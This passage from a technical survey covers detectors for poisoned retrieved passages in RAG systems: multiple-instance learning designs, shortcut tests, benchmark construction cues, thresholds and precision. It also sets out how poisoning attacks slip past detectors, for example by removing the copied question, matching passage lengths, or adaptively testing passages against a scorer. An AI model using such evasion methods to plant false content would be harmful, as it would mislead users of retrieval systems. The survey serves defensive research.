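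Jang and Kwon's main requirement is that a member's prediction depend only on that member's own features. Designs that pool features, including attention pooling, fail this requirement. Designs that score members separately and then pool the scores without attention meet it, but only if the members are independent. For dependent members, they conclude that the only suitable design is *conjunctive pooling*, which scores each member from its own features and then takes an attention-weighted average of the scores.

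Their experiment on sets of handwritten digits shows how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ. Additive pooling, in the third row, applies the attention weights to the features before it scores each member.

| Design | AUROC for whole sets | AUROC for single members |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| TransMIL, which lets members exchange information | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Additive pooling | 0.918 | 0.809 |
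| Conjunctive pooling | 0.946 | 0.952 |

Of the four detectors, TransMIL was the best at classifying contexts but little better than chance at classifying individual passages. An operator who chose a detector by context-level AUROC would have picked the worst one for deciding which passages to delete.

Conjunctive pooling cannot solve the bridge example, because a conjunctive detector could flag the other-bridge page and still fit every training label. The positive result for conjunctive pooling does not cover such cases, since its proof assumes that the lowest achievable error on sets equals a weighted sum of the lowest achievable errors on members. Weighting scores by attention can also leave false alarms uncorrected, as it did in the audio experiments by Wang and colleagues.

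For retrieval, Jang and Kwon's requirement favours a cross-encoder that processes the question with one passage at a time, because each passage's features then contain nothing from the other passages. A reranker that processes all the candidates together would violate the requirement, because the features of passage 5 could contain information from passage 2.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* found an extreme case of this mixing. The task was to find the first mistake in a step-by-step maths solution, using labels that showed only whether the final answer was right. Each member of a set was the solution up to a certain step, so the last member contained all the others. When the model took the maximum score over the set, it learned to make useful predictions only for the last member. A poisoning detector could fail in the same way if it took its features from a language model reading the passages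 in order, because the features at the last passage would reflect all the earlier ones.

That paper's remedy is a weighted average in which a member's weight grows exponentially with its score. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes the weights differ more. If passage 2 scores 0.9 and the other four score 0.1, passage 2 gets 36% of the weight at a temperature of 1 and 93% at 0.2. In one comparison, averaging with a temperature of 0.2 detected mistakes better than the other pooling methods, including conjunctive pooling, and nearly as well as a model trained on a label for every step.

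The theorem guarantees the right member labels only if the temperature is low enough, but Jia, Fang and colleagues used 1.0 in their main experiments. They chose that value using test problems with step labels, because they could not tell from labels on whole solutions which temperature was best for locating mistakes. An operator would face the same difficulty and would probably need some passage labels for tuning, even if training used none.

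### Detectors that learn what is missing

A detector can also fit the context labels without having found anything suspicious in any passage. Raff and Holt built a synthetic test for this failure. Every member of a set is a list of 16 random numbers, and there are three types:

- *Background* members have numbers centred on 0 and appear in every set.
- *Positive* members have numbers that are either more spread out than the background or centred on 1. A set is positive if it contains at least one.
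- *Marker* members have numbers close to −10. They are very easy to recognise and have no bearing on the correct label.

The test moves the marker between training and testing.

| | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sets | Background and 1–4 positive members | Background, 1–4 positive members and a marker |
| Negative sets | Background and a marker | Background only |

Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The correct rule labels a set positive if it contains a positive member, and the shortcut labels a set positive if it lacks a marker. In testing, the marker is moved from the negative sets to the positive ones, which doesn't affect the correct rule but makes the shortcut wrong every time. A model therefore fails if its AUROC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in testing.

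Raff and Holt trained each neural model on 100,000 sets and tested it on 10,000. Four popular designs, including attention pooling and TransMIL, learned the shortcut completely, with an AUROC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in testing. A fifth, based on a Hopfield network, hardly learned the training data.

Two neural models, mi-Net and CausalMIL, passed with a test AUROC of 1.000. mi-Net scores each member separately and takes the maximum, and CausalMIL is also built around the standard assumption. MI-Net, a different model that pools features and passes them to a further layer, was among the four that learned the shortcut.

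The difference comes from how an added member affects a set's score. In mi-Net, it can never lower the maximum, so a marker cannot make a set look negative. In MI-Net, the layer after pooling can give the marker's features a negative weight, so that a set without a marker scores higher than a set with one.

An unsound model can pass the test. Label copying, which ignores the standard assumption, passed with a test AUROC of 0.998, although its accuracy fell from 99% in training to 77% in testing. In a harder test, a set was positive only if it contained two different kinds of member. On this test, mi-Net's AUROC fell from 0.999 in training to 0.000 in testing, while attention pooling scored 1.000 in both. A detector for false claims spread over several passages would therefore need a different test from a detector for a single bad passage.

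Dhrubo, Alam, Raff, Holt and others (2025) later proposed a model that passes all of Raff and Holt's tests in *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning*. They blame the earlier failures on the unconstrained layer after pooling. Their replacement compares each member with learned patterns and bases its decision on how strongly they match. On CAMELYON16, a set of tissue images used to detect the spread of breast cancer, the model reached an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.740 for CausalMIL. DSMIL, a design they consider invalid, scored 0.894 there and also had the higher AUROC on three of the other five medical datasets.

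Dhrubo and colleagues attribute such advantages to signals that a valid model should not use. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark scores do not prove it. Their written description and pseudocode also differ on the order in which the model takes maximums and minimums, so anyone who adopts the model should run the tests on the actual code. For localization, they show sample images with detected regions highlighted but give no accuracy figures for individual members.

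### A missing-evidence test for retrieval

Poisoning benchmarks may allow the same shortcut. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, planted passages nearly filled the context on NQ, so poisoned contexts seldom contained genuine evidence. Clean contexts often contain it, because benchmark questions usually have an answer somewhere in the collection. A detector could therefore learn to flag contexts that lack genuine evidence. This is an inference from Raff and Holt's results, which involved no retrieved text, and nobody has shown that a published poisoning detector behaves this way.

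Such a detector would do well on the benchmark but badly in use. It would flag ordinary searches where the retriever finds nothing useful. If one in ten users' questions ended that way, the detector would raise 10,000 false alarms per 100,000 questions. It would also miss passage 2 whenever the town history was in the same context. Raff and Holt mention a similar weakness in antivirus programs, which attackers have evaded by adding harmless content to malicious files.

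Detectors that pool features across passages are the most vulnerable to these errors. A detector that scores each passage separately and takes the maximum cannot learn to flag a context because something is missing from the other passages, but it can still give a high score to a harmless passage that appears alongside the poisoned one. CEG-RAG's vulnerability is unclear because CyberScienceLab has not published its aggregation rule.

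A test for the shortcut needs four kinds of context:

| Planted passage | Genuine evidence | Veldin Bridge example | Correct decision | Missing-evidence shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Five planted paragraphs | Flag | Flag |
| No | Yes | The town history and four harmless pages | Do not flag | Do not flag |
| Yes | Yes | The town history, passage 2 and three harmless pages | Flag | Do not flag |
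| No | No | Five harmless pages, none with an opening date | Do not flag | Flag |

Researchers would train the detector on the first two kinds of context, as in a typical benchmark, and test it on the last two, where the correct rule has an AUROC of 1 and the shortcut has an AUROC of 0. They could create failed searches by removing the supporting passages from the knowledge base and running the retriever again. Each test question should appear in both kinds of test context, so that the detector cannot succeed by recognising the subject.

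If the score is low, researchers could add failed searches labeled "clean" to the training data, along with poisoned contexts that contain genuine evidence, and then repeat the test on new questions. If the score rose sharply, the original training data was probably at fault. If it stayed low, researchers could next try a design that scores passages separately.

### Attention weights as evidence

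Attention weights are a convenient way to look for the poisoned passage because the detector already produces them. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022, *Is Attention Interpretation?*) measured how well these weights separate the positive members of a positive set from the rest. They used artificial vectors, handwritten digits and measurements of tumour cells. For each task, they trained 100 copies of each of the five best model configurations, varying only the random starting point.

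On tasks that followed the standard MIL assumption, the weights had an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. They were usually informative, but their AUROC varied widely between copies. On the artificial vectors, it differed by as much as 0.74 between copies of one configuration, even though every copy classified the validation sets perfectly. An operator could not have identified a bad copy from its context accuracy.

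Each set in these experiments had 250 members, about half of them positive. Haab and colleagues report that their results changed little with other settings, except when positive members were extremely rare or the sets were very small. A context of five passages is a very small set, so the averages may not apply to retrieval.

Attention can also find some of the positive members and overlook the rest. Shin, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Network Inversion for Key Instance Detection in Multiple Instance Learning*, compared attention pooling with a model that takes the maximum member score. Attention classified more sets correctly, with 99.6% against 80.4% on sets of 400 digits and 90.9% against 86.8% on colon images, but the maximum model was better at finding the positive members in both datasets. Attention was better at finding them only in a dataset of breast cancer images.

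Attention concentrated too heavily on a few obvious positive members. If an attacker plants five paragraphs and the detector gives nearly all the weight to one, removing that one leaves four in place. The operator could rescore the context after each deletion, but the detector might miss the less obvious paragraphs once the obvious one is gone.

Shin and colleagues reduced this problem without retraining the model. After the model classifies a set as positive, their method adjusts the input in small steps that strengthen the positive prediction and shrink whatever does not contribute to it. The model then recomputes its attention weights on the adjusted input. In their image experiments, the new weights identified clearly more of the positive members. A poisoning detector would have to adjust passage vectors rather than pixels, which they did not try. The method also strengthens whatever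 the model already relies on, so if the model relies on the other-bridge page, the method would probably increase that page's weight.

Haab and colleagues suggest averaging the attention weights of several models. They counted a result as bad if the weights had an AUROC of 0.65 or less. On the standard task with artificial vectors, 5.3% of single models were bad, but none of the averages over 20 models with different configurations were. When a positive set had to contain two kinds of member, averaging cut the share of bad results from 69.3% to 15.3%.

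Averaging works when the models make different mistakes. If the training contexts always pair passage 2 with passage 5, all 20 models may make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like strong evidence. An operator can catch this by having someone check the blamed passages in a random sample of flagged contexts. If the detector blames the wrong passage in 10% of flagged contexts, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one error.

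## Benchmark cues, thresholds and changed attacks

A detector can also flag the right passage in every test context by relying on a trait that the next attack will not share. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question at the start of each planted passage, so passage 2 in the bridge example would begin "When did the Veldin Bridge open?" A detector that flagged any passage containing the user's question would find passage 2 without using its false date. It would miss the same passage if the attacker left the question out, and it would wrongly flag a help page that used the question as a heading. The copied question is a *construction cue*, a surface trait that results from how someone made the test poison.

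Labeling each passage would show whether the planted paragraph or the other-bridge page is poisoned, but it would not solve this problem. If every planted passage in the training data contains the question and no clean passage does, the rule "contains the question" still gives the correct label for every passage and context. Distinguishing that rule from one that detects poison requires different examples, such as poisoned passages that do not contain the question.

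### Two measures of a poison set

In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym proposed two measures that researchers can compute from the planted and clean text alone, before running any detector. *Containment* is the share of planted passages that contain the target question word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. *Length overlap* is the share of planted passages with word counts between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean collection.

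They tested the measures on four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents: general text for NQ questions, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. Each collection had 100 target questions, 40 of them for evaluation, and the retriever returned ten candidates per question without a reranker. They ran four kinds of attack against ten defences. Seven defences re-implemented published methods, including RAGuard (Cheng et al.) and the first stage of TrustRAG, as well as RAGDefender, which groups similar passages and removes the suspicious group. The other three all used their own learned scorer, each with a different threshold rule.

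The table shows the two measures for PoisonedRAG's poison and the results of two deliberately crude detectors. One looks only for the target question, and the other flags short passages.

| Collection | Containment | Length overlap | Question check: poison missed / clean flagged | Length check: poison missed / clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% / 2.5% | 100% / 0.0% |
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
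| Financial | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.9% / 29.8% | 100% / 0.0% |
| Legal | 1.00 | 0.00 | 7.7% / 2.9% | 99.2% / 0.0% |

The overlap in the legal data means little because Kumar and Sahaym cut the contracts into passages of exactly 150 words, so any other length falls outside the contract passages' range of lengths.

On the medical collection, four of the eight distinct scoring methods missed no poison, as did both crude checks. Kumar and Sahaym conclude that near-perfect detection on such a test set is no evidence that a detector uses anything besides the cue. Nor is it evidence that the detector uses the cue, which has to be checked by removing the cue and testing again.

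### Removing the copied question

For NQ, Kumar and Sahaym used the passages released with PoisonedRAG. They ran every defence on those passages twice, once with the question at the start, as the attack's code inserts them, and once with only the question deleted. The retriever found 93% of the shortened passages, compared with 99% of the full passages. Bracketed figures in the table are the shares of clean passages wrongly flagged.

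| Detector | Poison missed, with question | Poison missed, without | AUROC, with question | AUROC, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard (Cheng et al.) | 19.1% (6.5%) | 76.3% (6.1%) | 0.953 | 0.758 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% (14.9%) | 7.0% (15.3%) | No score | No score |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% (2.5%) | 17.2% (11.7%) | No score | No score |
| Learned scorer | 1.5% (1.0%) | 11.8% (1.4%) | 1.000 | 0.990 |
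| Question check | 0.0% (2.5%) | 88.2% (2.3%) | 1.000 | 0.718 |

Among the published defences that had worked well, RAGuard (Cheng et al.) had the largest drop in performance. This is plausible because one of its tests removes passages that are unusually similar to the question. Cheng and colleagues report that the filter is effective on large datasets, even against strong adaptive attacks. The new result does not refute theirs, because it comes from a re-implementation on a much smaller collection. But it suggests that a good score against PoisonedRAG's standard passages is weak evidence of how well a defence handles passages without the question.

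TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up better, and did so again when Kumar and Sahaym ran the original code for both. With ten candidates per question, TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages with the copied question and 98.0% without it. However, both filters look for groups of similar passages, and PoisonedRAG plants five similar passages for every question. This redundancy is also a construction cue that remains when the copied question is removed, and an attack that planted a single passage would not have it.

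The copied question also changes how informative a context-level label is. In the tests with the original code, the five passages that the Contriever retriever ranked highest included an average of 4.79 planted ones with the question and 2.40 without it. Under label copying, about 4% of the "poisoned" labels would be wrong with the question and up to 52% without it. Multiple-instance learning therefore has much more room to improve on label copying when the question is removed. The question also affects how to interpret the filters' results, because when it was included, all five passages were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG returned an empty context for 84.

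Kumar and Sahaym warn that their two measures predicted the wrong direction of change for 40 of the 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence, which is little better than chance. They therefore claim only that the measures identify test sets that are too easy, not that they predict which detector will fail. Even this claim has limited support because it rests on only four collections.

Errors in re-implemented detectors are another risk. In an earlier draft of the paper, a re-implementation of DRS, a detector that looks for unusual shifts in embeddings, wrongly flagged 94.5% of clean medical passages because of a bug in the re-implementation. The corrected version flagged 3.5%. The result for RAGuard (Cheng et al.) is safer than most because the comparison changes only the copied question, but nobody has yet repeated it with the original filter.

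### How other evaluations made their poison

Kumar and Sahaym also checked how 21 published defence evaluations made their poison.

| Construction of the test poison | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contains the target question | 8 |
| No copied question, but a length or repetition cue instead | 5 |
| A different construction without the question | 2 |
| Impossible to determine from what was published | 6 |

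The eight include *Who Taught the Lie?* and RAGForensics, the tracing system that works from users' complaints. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Kumar and Sahaym found the question in all 500 planted passages they checked and in none of 9,500 clean ones. In the evaluation of an attention-based filter, the planted passages had 119–162 words and the clean ones had exactly 100, so counting words detected the planted passages with an AUROC of 0.999.

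Only three of the 21 evaluations test poison from which the question has been removed, and all three report attack success without a false-positive rate. Filters failed in two of these tests. The third paper describes removing the question as the default, but its released code contains no such step.

CEG-RAG is not among the 21, and its documentation is unclear about whether its poisoned passages contain the question. CyberScienceLab writes that it poisoned each collection "using the PoisonedRAG attack", which could mean passages with the question, as PoisonedRAG's code inserts them, or without it, as PoisonedRAG's archive stores them. The file names do not resolve the ambiguity. The lab lists the poisoned files in its repository, so computing their containment would be a quick and useful check.

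If the planted passages contain the question, CEG-RAG could easily have learned to use it to detect them. A cross-encoder processes the question and passage together, so its vector may well encode an exact match. CEG-RAG's high localization rates would be consistent with this explanation, because the cue marks each planted passage individually. Appending the question to every candidate before reranking, as Yang and colleagues did, would remove most of the difference between planted and clean passages. CyberScienceLab does not mention such a step.

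### Ranking well and deciding badly

Suppose a detector scores each poisoned passage 0.9 and each clean one 0.1, then averages the scores in each context. In training, all five passages in every poisoned context are planted, so poisoned contexts score 0.90 and clean ones 0.10, and the operator sets the threshold halfway, at 0.50. If an attacker then plants only one of the five passages, poisoned contexts score 0.26. They still rank above the clean ones, so AUROC is 1.0, but they fall below the threshold and the detector misses all of them.

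A detector can rank passages well and still miss most of the poison at its deployed threshold. Kumar and Sahaym's learned scorer originally missed none of PoisonedRAG's medical poison. They then matched the planted passages to the length of clean ones, using meaningless filler so that no other content changed. The scorer's AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poison at its deployed threshold, and the share of planted passages reaching the generator rose from 0% to 94%.

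A threshold that flagged 5% of clean passages would have lowered the miss rate considerably, to 32.1% of poisoned passages. Kumar and Sahaym traced much of the failure to a single input, document length. When they retrained the scorer without it, the miss rate at the deployed threshold was 2.6%. The original scorer had apparently learned that short documents were poisoned, so it treated longer ones as safe.

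A model built from decision trees, using the same inputs, avoided this failure and missed none of the lengthened poison. But when Kumar and Sahaym removed both the length cue and the copied question, the tree model missed all the poison and its AUROC fell to 0.571, which is close to guessing and too poor a ranking for any threshold to fix.

RAGuard (Cheng et al.) had a similar problem on NQ. Without the copied question, it would have missed 79.6% of the poison even at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean passages, so most of its loss came from its scores rather than the threshold. An operator who saw only the jump in misses couldn't tell whether the detector needed retraining or just a new threshold. Reporting AUROC together with the miss and false-positive rates at the deployed threshold makes it possible to distinguish these cases.

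Which cue matters also varies between collections. Removing the copied question raised the learned scorer's miss rate by 42 percentage points on financial text and by 1 point on medical text. Matching lengths raised it by 98 points on medical text and by 1 point on financial text. A researcher who tried only one of these changes could easily conclude, wrongly, that a detector was robust.

Easy test sets also cannot show whether a threshold is good. When a cue separates the two classes almost completely, nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, and most thresholds give the same decisions. Kumar and Sahaym found that three threshold rules agreed on every passage in 12 of 26 combinations of collection and attack.

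### One poisoned context in 1,000

A detector can keep its miss and false-positive rates in live use and still produce mostly false alarms, because poison is rare. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct. If π is the share of contexts that contain poison, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate,

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned contexts (T = 0.95, close to CEG-RAG's detection rate on NQ) and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones (F = 0.02). If one context in 1,000 is poisoned (π = 0.001), the detector raises 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones in 100,000 contexts. Its precision is 95/2,093, or about 4.5%, with about 21 false alarms for each correct one.

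The table keeps T at 0.95 and varies the other two rates.

| Share of contexts poisoned | Precision at F = 2% | Precision at F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 32.4% | 90.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 48.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 8.7% |

Published tests usually resemble the top row. CyberScienceLab attacked half of the questions in each of CEG-RAG's datasets, and *RevPRAG* used 1,500 poisoned and 1,500 benign examples per dataset. Balanced data is fine for measuring T and F, since neither rate depends directly on how common poison is. Precision and overall accuracy do depend on it, so those figures don't carry over to settings with a different share of poison.

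Even with a precision of 4.5%, the detector in the example is worth running if missing an attack does more harm than 21 false alarms. That seems plausible for a hospital system that automatically replaces suspect passages, provided the replacements are nearly as good. It is much less plausible if someone has to read every flagged context.

Small tests also cannot show that F is low enough. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean contexts, the test rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. *RevPRAG* held out 20% of each dataset for testing, or about 300 benign examples if the split kept the balance between benign and poisoned examples. Zero false alarms on 300 examples is still compatible with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, precision would be only 8.7% if one context in 1,000 were poisoned. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean contexts.

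### Thresholds from balanced training

Balanced data is convenient for training because it gives the detector many poisoned examples, but it also builds a 50% poisoning rate into the detector's scores. If the scores are well calibrated on this data, 95% of the training contexts that score 0.95 are poisoned. In live traffic, where poison is much rarer, a context with the same score is much less likely to be poisoned.

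The conversion uses odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. For a detector trained on equal numbers of poisoned and clean contexts,

live odds = s/(1 − s) × π/(1 − π),

where s is the score. At π = 0.001, the second factor is 1/999. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a 0.1% chance of poison, a score of 0.95 to 1.9%, and only a score of 0.999 to 50%.

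A threshold of 0.5 minimises the number of mistakes when half of the contexts are poisoned. In live traffic, the detector in the earlier example would be wrong about 2% of the time, while one that never flagged anything would be wrong only 0.1% of the time. A detector should still flag some contexts, because misses usually do more harm than false alarms. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule. If a miss does ρ times as much harm as a false alarm, the detector should flag a context whenever the chance of poison is at least 1/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 20, that is a 4.8% chance, which corresponds to a score of about 0.98 after balanced training, still far above 0.5.

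Correcting for the poisoning rate may not be enough. The scorer in the experiments had learned its probabilities from data in which 34% of candidate passages were poisoned, but the rate in the test sets ranged from 9% to 75%. Adjusting for this difference did not lower the total cost of errors on the medical or financial collections, and it raised the cost on the legal one from 200 to 325 per 1,000 questions. The adjustment assumes that poisoned and clean contexts otherwise look the same as in training. If the scores are already badly calibrated for the new text, adjusting them for the poisoning rate does not help.

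The right threshold for a context-level detector also depends on the witness rate, the share of passages in a poisoned context that are planted. In the averaging example, the threshold of 0.50 was wrong because each poisoned context held one planted passage instead of five. Correcting for the share of contexts that are poisoned would not have fixed this error.

An operator can avoid estimating either rate by scoring contexts believed to be clean and picking a threshold that few of them exceed. This sets the false-positive rate directly but leaves the miss rate unknown, and it needs a large sample. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated DRS on only 20 questions per collection, aiming to flag 1% of clean passages, but it flagged 10.3% in their tests. For a target of 0.1%, even in a sample of 1,000 clean contexts only about one would exceed the threshold, so the estimate would depend heavily on that one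 context.

### When the pipeline or the attack changes

Most of the evidence so far comes from PoisonedRAG attacks on pipelines without a reranker. In two papers from 2026, PoisonedRAG's success rate dropped sharply in more complete pipelines, while newer attacks largely avoided the drop. The table gives the attack success rates on NQ.

| Experiment | Attack | Retriever only | Fuller pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
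| *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, six generators, chunking and reranking added | PoisonedRAG | 86–93% | 12–15% |
| | New attack | 91–96% | 92–96% |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, reranking added | PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| | New attack | 82.2% | 72.2% |

A fuller pipeline weakened PoisonedRAG by different amounts in the two experiments. Several differences in setup could explain this, including how documents were split and which generator was used. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned their rerankers on clean text from the same subject area, which an operator might do anyway to improve search results. In both experiments, the protection did not extend to an attack designed with the reranker in mind. With only one planted passage per question, the attack by Yang and colleagues still succeeded 58.6% of the time on NQ and 31.6% on MS MARCO.

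Chunking, the splitting of documents into passages, moderately affected the success of the new attack in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. The attack succeeded roughly 87–94% of the time with 512-character passages. With 128-character passages, it succeeded 80–86% of the time if the system split documents before embedding them and 70–77% if it split them afterwards. An operator who changes these settings for other reasons, such as speed, may therefore also change how often poisoning succeeds.

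Existing defences did worse against the new attacks. On NQ, PoisonedRAG succeeded 21.8% of the time against TrustRAG, and the attack by Yang and colleagues succeeded 48.0% of the time. Against RobustRAG, the rates were 28.8% and 69.2%. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* reports that TrustRAG reduced the other new attack's success rate only to 68–79% across four generators and three datasets.

These are success rates for whole systems, and neither comparison includes CEG-RAG, so they do not show how a detector trained on context labels would perform. But the results from Yang and colleagues give some idea of how many planted passages such a detector would receive in each context. They planted five passages per question and kept five after reranking, so their measure of how much poison got through is the share of those five places that planted passages filled. On NQ, PoisonedRAG filled 91%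 of the places without a reranker and 24% with one, or about 1.2 passages out of five. Their new attack filled 84%, or about 4.2.

The witness rate can therefore vary widely with the reranker and the attack, even when the attacker always plants five passages. This variation matters most for a detector that averages passage scores.

### Training on one attack

Moradi and colleagues tested CEG-RAG on three datasets but with only one attack, PoisonedRAG. Using several datasets checks whether a detector copes with new questions, which is much easier than coping with new poison. For example, Kumar and Sahaym trained the learned scorer in the October study on poison for HotpotQA and MS MARCO questions. It reached an AUROC of 1.000 on PoisonedRAG's NQ passages, or 0.990 without the copied question. On the hardest version of the NQ poison, which lacked the profiled cues, its AUROC fell to 0.518 and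 it missed 94.8%. The retriever still found 86% of these poisoned passages.

An attacker who can test passages against the detector does even more damage. When Kumar and Sahaym simulated one, their scorer's miss rate rose from 3.0% to 97.7%. The attacker's passages also raised the miss rate of RAGuard (Cheng et al.) from 16.2% to 89.7%, although the attacker had never tested passages against RAGuard. TrustRAG's first stage missed only 6.9%, but it also flagged 48.7% of clean passages.

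Some developers of trained defences acknowledge this limit. RAGuard-ZKIP, presented in *RAGuard* (2026), trains its retriever on clean and artificially poisoned passages, and the paper describes this training as "limited to poison distributions seen during training". The system therefore adds a second layer, which the paper calls attack-agnostic. This layer generates the answer again with each passage left out in turn and removes passages that have an unusual influence on it. The survey found that the paper's evaluation used only the developers' own rewritten documents and gave no false-positive rate, so how well the second layer handles unfamiliar attacks remains uncertain.

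CEG-RAG has no comparable second layer, and all its poisoned training examples come from successful PoisonedRAG attacks. Adding other attacks would probably help. The *RevPRAG* data, for example, includes poison from at least three attacks. But if every attack appears in both the training and test sets, a good result does not show that the detector can handle an unfamiliar one.

A more demanding test would leave one attack out of training. Researchers would set the threshold using clean contexts, then test on the omitted attack with one to five planted passages per question. If AUROC stayed high while misses rose, choosing a new threshold might be enough. If AUROC fell towards 0.5, the detector would need examples of the new attack, and an operator would first have to discover that the attack was happening.

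## Detectors trained on answer-level or sequence-level labels

A context-level label covers a whole text, but the evidence for it may lie in a small part. Researchers have trained several other detectors on labels of this kind, to recognise poisoned answers, factual errors, and dangerous requests inside long prompts. How relevant their results are to poisoned contexts depends on what is labelled, what parts it consists of and what the label means.

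### Reading the generator's activations

*RevPRAG* comes closest to CEG-RAG's task. It labels each run of the generator by whether the answer was the attacker's. The detector doesn't divide a run into instances, so it uses ordinary supervised learning rather than multiple-instance learning.

The generator reads the question and the five retrieved passages as one long prompt. At the last token of that prompt (a token is a word or part of one), every layer of the model produces a vector of activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the next word. The detector collects these vectors from all layers, rescales them and compresses them with ResNet18, a network originally designed for images. Training uses three examples at a time: an anchor, another example of the same class and one of the opposite class. The loss is

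L = max(d(anchor, same) − d(anchor, opposite) + margin, 0),

where d is the distance between two compressed vectors. The loss reaches zero once the opposite example is farther away than the same-class one by at least the margin. To judge a new answer, the detector finds the closest of 100 labelled reference examples and copies its label. This takes about two milliseconds, and the activations exist before the generator writes its first word, so a system could in principle withhold the answer "1947" altogether.

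The table gives the range of results over five generators, from GPT2-XL to Llama 2 13B, with five planted passages per question.

| Dataset | Poisoned answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 98.2–99.4% | 0.6–1.9% |
| HotpotQA | 97.0–98.5% | 1.6–7.0% |
| MS-MARCO | 97.8–99.9% | 0.1–2.5% |

The detection rates hardly vary, but the false-positive rates do, and they matter more when poison is rare. With Llama 2 7B as the generator, the detector wrongly flagged 0.6% of correct answers on NQ and 6.1% on HotpotQA. If one answer in 1,000 were poisoned, the detector would raise about 6 false alarms for each poisoned answer it caught on NQ and about 62 on HotpotQA.

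Planting fewer passages made little difference. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned answers flagged, then the share of correct answers flagged, on HotpotQA with five retrieved passages.

| Planted passages | GPT2-XL | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 97.2% / 1.6% | 98.5% / 6.1% | 97.7% / 2.2% |
| Three | 96.3% / 1.1% | 98.6% / 4.3% | 99.5% / 0.4% |
| One | 97.0% / 4.9% | 98.8% / 3.1% | 98.9% / 2.2% |

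The detector's developers attribute this to the planted text's close match to the question, which leads the generator to rely on it. The labels probably matter just as much. They cover only successful attacks, so the bottom row leaves out single passages that failed. An attack that succeeds with one passage may well leave the same trace in the generator as one that succeeds with five. *When Context Bites* (2026) instead uses D-SCAN, a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the generator's attention to the retrieved documents, and reports that it detects poison whether or not the attack succeeds.

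Ordinary mistakes, such as answering 1932 because of the travel blog, are also missing from the test, so the published false-positive rates don't cover them. Suppose the system answers 1,000 unattacked questions and gets 70% right, as it did on NQ in the original PoisonedRAG experiments. A 1% false-positive rate on the 700 correct answers gives 7 false alarms. If the detector also flagged half of the 300 wrong answers, it would raise another 150. This could happen because LLM Factoscope, which was designed to detect a model's own factual errors, did nearly as well in the same comparison, flagging 94–95% of poisoned answers and 2–3% of correct ones. The activations that distinguish poisoned answers may therefore overlap with those that distinguish ordinary errors.

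The detector cannot identify which passage is poisoned. The activations at the last token mix information from the whole prompt, and neither the labels nor the network separates one passage's contribution from another's. An operator could remove one passage at a time and see when the detector's output changes, which takes five more runs. That might identify passage 2 in the Veldin Bridge context, but if the attacker had planted all five passages, removing any one would probably not change the output. The operator also needs access to the generator's activations, so the method won't work with most commercial models reached over the internet.

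*RevPRAG* also compares its method with a simpler one, a RoBERTa text classifier that judges the retrieved content. The classifier flagged 95–98% of the poisoned cases and 2–7% of the correct ones. It performed somewhat worse than reading the activations but requires no access to the generator, which is encouraging for detectors that act earlier.

### Tokens as members of an answer

*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) uses multiple-instance learning to detect *hallucinations*, false statements that a language model makes without any attacker. In its detector, HaMI, each set is an answer and the members are the answer's tokens. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was wrong, and that judgment is the set's label. The models answered from memory, without retrieved passages.

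The standard MIL assumption suits this task well. In the sentence "The Veldin Bridge, a steel arch, opened in 1947", only the date is false, and the label doesn't include the error's location. Earlier detectors often used one fixed token, such as the last, and could miss an error elsewhere in the sentence. HaMI instead scores every token from the model's internal vector for it and averages the top k scores, where k is a tenth of the answer's length in tokens, rounded down, plus one. For a 25-token answer, it averages the top three.

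Training compares wrong answers with correct ones. If S⁺ is the score of a wrong answer and S⁻ that of a correct one, the main loss is

L = 1 − S⁺ + S⁻.

The loss falls as the most suspicious tokens in wrong answers score higher and the most suspicious tokens in correct answers score lower. A second term, (s_i − s_{i−1})², penalizes large differences between the scores of neighbouring tokens, on the reasoning that each token depends on those before it.

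Niu and colleagues also added a measure of the model's consistency. The system answers the same question several times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning. HaMI then multiplies each token's vector by 1 + λP, where P is the share of answers in the same group and λ sets the strength of the effect. The model should give the same date for the bridge's opening each time if it has learned that date, but its answers may vary if it hasn't.

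### Taking the maximum of each feature

HaMI's consistency check takes a lot of computation, and Fujikawa and Sato asked whether a better way of combining the tokens could replace it. They kept the same sets, members and kind of label, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. Their detector computes 256 learned features from the model's internal vector for each token, takes the highest value of each feature over all tokens, and passes these values to a linear classifier. Unlike HaMI, which pools token scores, it can combine clues from different tokens.

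They compared the designs on four question sets with answers averaging 6 to 35 tokens. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four sets.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
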